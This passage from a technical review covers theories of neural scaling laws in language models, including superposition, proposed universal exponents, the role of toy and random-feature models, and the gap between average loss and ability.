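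The power laws in language models might have a geometric cause. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and reconstructs it. The features occur with different frequencies. The network can give the m most common features their own directions and ignore the rest, or it can store nearly all the features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

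If the network ignores the rare features, the loss is proportional to their total frequency. When the k-th feature's frequency falls as k⁻ᵃ, with a above 1, this gives a width exponent of a − 1, the same as for random features on a random target. With strong superposition, the error comes from overlaps between feature directions. When the number of directions far exceeds the width m, the largest squared overlap is at least about 1/m in any arrangement. The loss then falls as 1/m for many frequency distributions. For steep distributions, Liu and colleagues found empirically that the exponent rises to 2(a − 1).

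Changing the feature frequencies therefore separates the two accounts. Doubling the width divides the loss by the following factors:

| Decay of feature frequency a | Random features, or no superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

Liu and colleagues confirmed this pattern in their small network, using weight decay to control the amount of superposition. In four families of language models, the fitted width exponent was 0.91, and the overlaps between token vectors fell roughly as 1/m. But they did not change the data or the superposition in those models, so the evidence from language is only a matching exponent. The larger models were also deeper, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to width alone.

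Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and propose that current language models share a fixed set of exponents. The loss above the floor would be the sum of three terms, proportional to 1/width, 1/depth and 1/(cube root of training time). Data and architecture would change only the coefficients. With the best split between model size and training time, this loss would fall as 1/(sixth root of computation), so halving it would take 64 times the computation.

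The evidence on this proposal is mixed. Two fits to the same set of language models, Chinchilla, gave data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, both close to 1/3. Under the proposal, a better optimiser should change only a coefficient, which fits the roughly constant advantage of Muon in language models better than the growing advantage in Ramani and Jain's random-feature experiments. But the exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and observed are only about half of 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents depend on the data early in training and become universal later. Some of the difference may also come from the fits, since Cagnetta and colleagues compared slopes without subtracting a floor from the loss.

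Barkeshli and colleagues also varied the data while keeping the architecture the same. They trained two-layer transformers on text of increasing complexity, starting with text in which each token depends only on the one before:

| Training text | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Each token depends only on the previous one | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
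| Written by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

If the width exponent were universal, the values in the first column of numbers would all be similar. But these networks were small, and Liu and Gore's formula is meant for large, well-trained models.

### The debate over minimal models

Simon and colleagues make the most extensive recent case for simple solvable models. The fourteen coauthors include Atanasov and Bordelon, who helped develop the noisy random-feature model, and Michaud, who proposed the discrete-skills account. They compare solvable models to the hydrogen atom, which gives physicists intuition about more complicated atoms. They think deep learning suits this approach because researchers know the equations of training exactly and can measure every weight. The obstacle is complexity, which a theory can handle by describing averages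 such as the test loss instead of individual weights.

They want a future theory to start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, and have clearly stated limits. They accept that linearised networks do not meet this standard, because these models leave out feature learning and often overestimate how much data a network needs. They answer the objection that language models are too complicated for such a theory by arguing that understanding one component can already be useful. Their best example is a rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width, derived from the infinite-width limit in which features keep changing during training. With this rule, engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a much larger one. The theory successfully predicts the effect of an intervention here, although it does not fully explain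 why the method works so well at practical widths.

Simon and colleagues also propose a more general discretization hypothesis, which holds that finite networks approximate infinite ones and that finite size typically worsens performance while saving resources. The noisy random-feature model is a simple case because finite width enters it only as an error. A benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute the hypothesis. Nguyen and Barbier's narrow networks, which outperformed wider ones, do not yet refute it because better regularisation might remove the advantage.

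One reason for scepticism is that random features produce a power law without learning any representation of the data. In the Gaussian theory, the error depends only on variances and covariances, so replacing photographs with random noise would give the same learning curve if the noise had the same covariance and the same covariances with the target. Because the noise would contain no objects, a theory that predicts the curve from variances and covariances alone cannot explain what a network has learned about objects.

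Experiments on small transformers support this concern. Barkeshli and colleagues recovered many of the standard scaling results for language using two-layer transformers with a context window of only 100 tokens. They also reproduced much of a well-known disagreement about how to divide computation between model size and data, which depends largely on whether one counts the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Networks this small lack most of the abilities that make large models interesting, so the scaling curve alone cannot explain those abilities.

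A toy model may also match a network for the wrong reason. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Ziming Liu answers this objection by proposing to connect the toy model to the real one through intermediate cases, changing one property at a time. If the behaviour changes at some step, the property changed at that step is what the toy model was missing. Bordelon and colleagues did something similar when they moved from linear networks to waves on a circle and then to images. The eventual mismatch on CIFAR-5M suggests that their toy model lacks features outside the initial span.

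### What the models leave out for language

Random-feature models take a fixed list of numbers, usually Gaussian, as input, while a language model reads a sequence of discrete tokens. The number of earlier tokens that help predict the next one grows with the amount of training text, and this growth is central to the explanation by Cagnetta and colleagues. A model with a fixed list of features has no equivalent to this growth. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that token sequences do not form an obvious smooth surface, which makes the geometric theory hard to apply directly to text.

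Training also changes which earlier tokens a transformer's attention layers use for each prediction, and fixed random features cannot adapt in this way. Researchers have solved some simple models of attention, but Simon and colleagues note that such nonlinear models each capture only part of learning and do not yet form a common framework.

The loss function can also create a power law, even with a single weight. Language models minimise cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct token. Suppose a weight w gives the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Gradient descent on cross-entropy increases w at the rate 1/(1 + eʷ), so eʷ eventually grows in proportion to the training time t and the loss falls as 1/t. With squared error, a single linear weight approaches its target exponentially, so a power law requires many eigenvalues of different sizes. Liu and Gore's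 cube-root law also comes from the nonlinear conversion of outputs into probabilities, but through a more complicated mechanism.

Average loss is also different from ability. In the Pythia models, most tokens had a loss close to zero, and the average came mainly from a minority of tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits. A model could gain a useful skill that affects few of these tokens while its average loss barely changes. In the discrete-skills account, one could use how often the training text requires a skill to forecast when it will appear. Random-feature models predict when a network learns each eigenfunction, but an eigenfunction need not correspond to any ability that people would test, such as arithmetic or translation.
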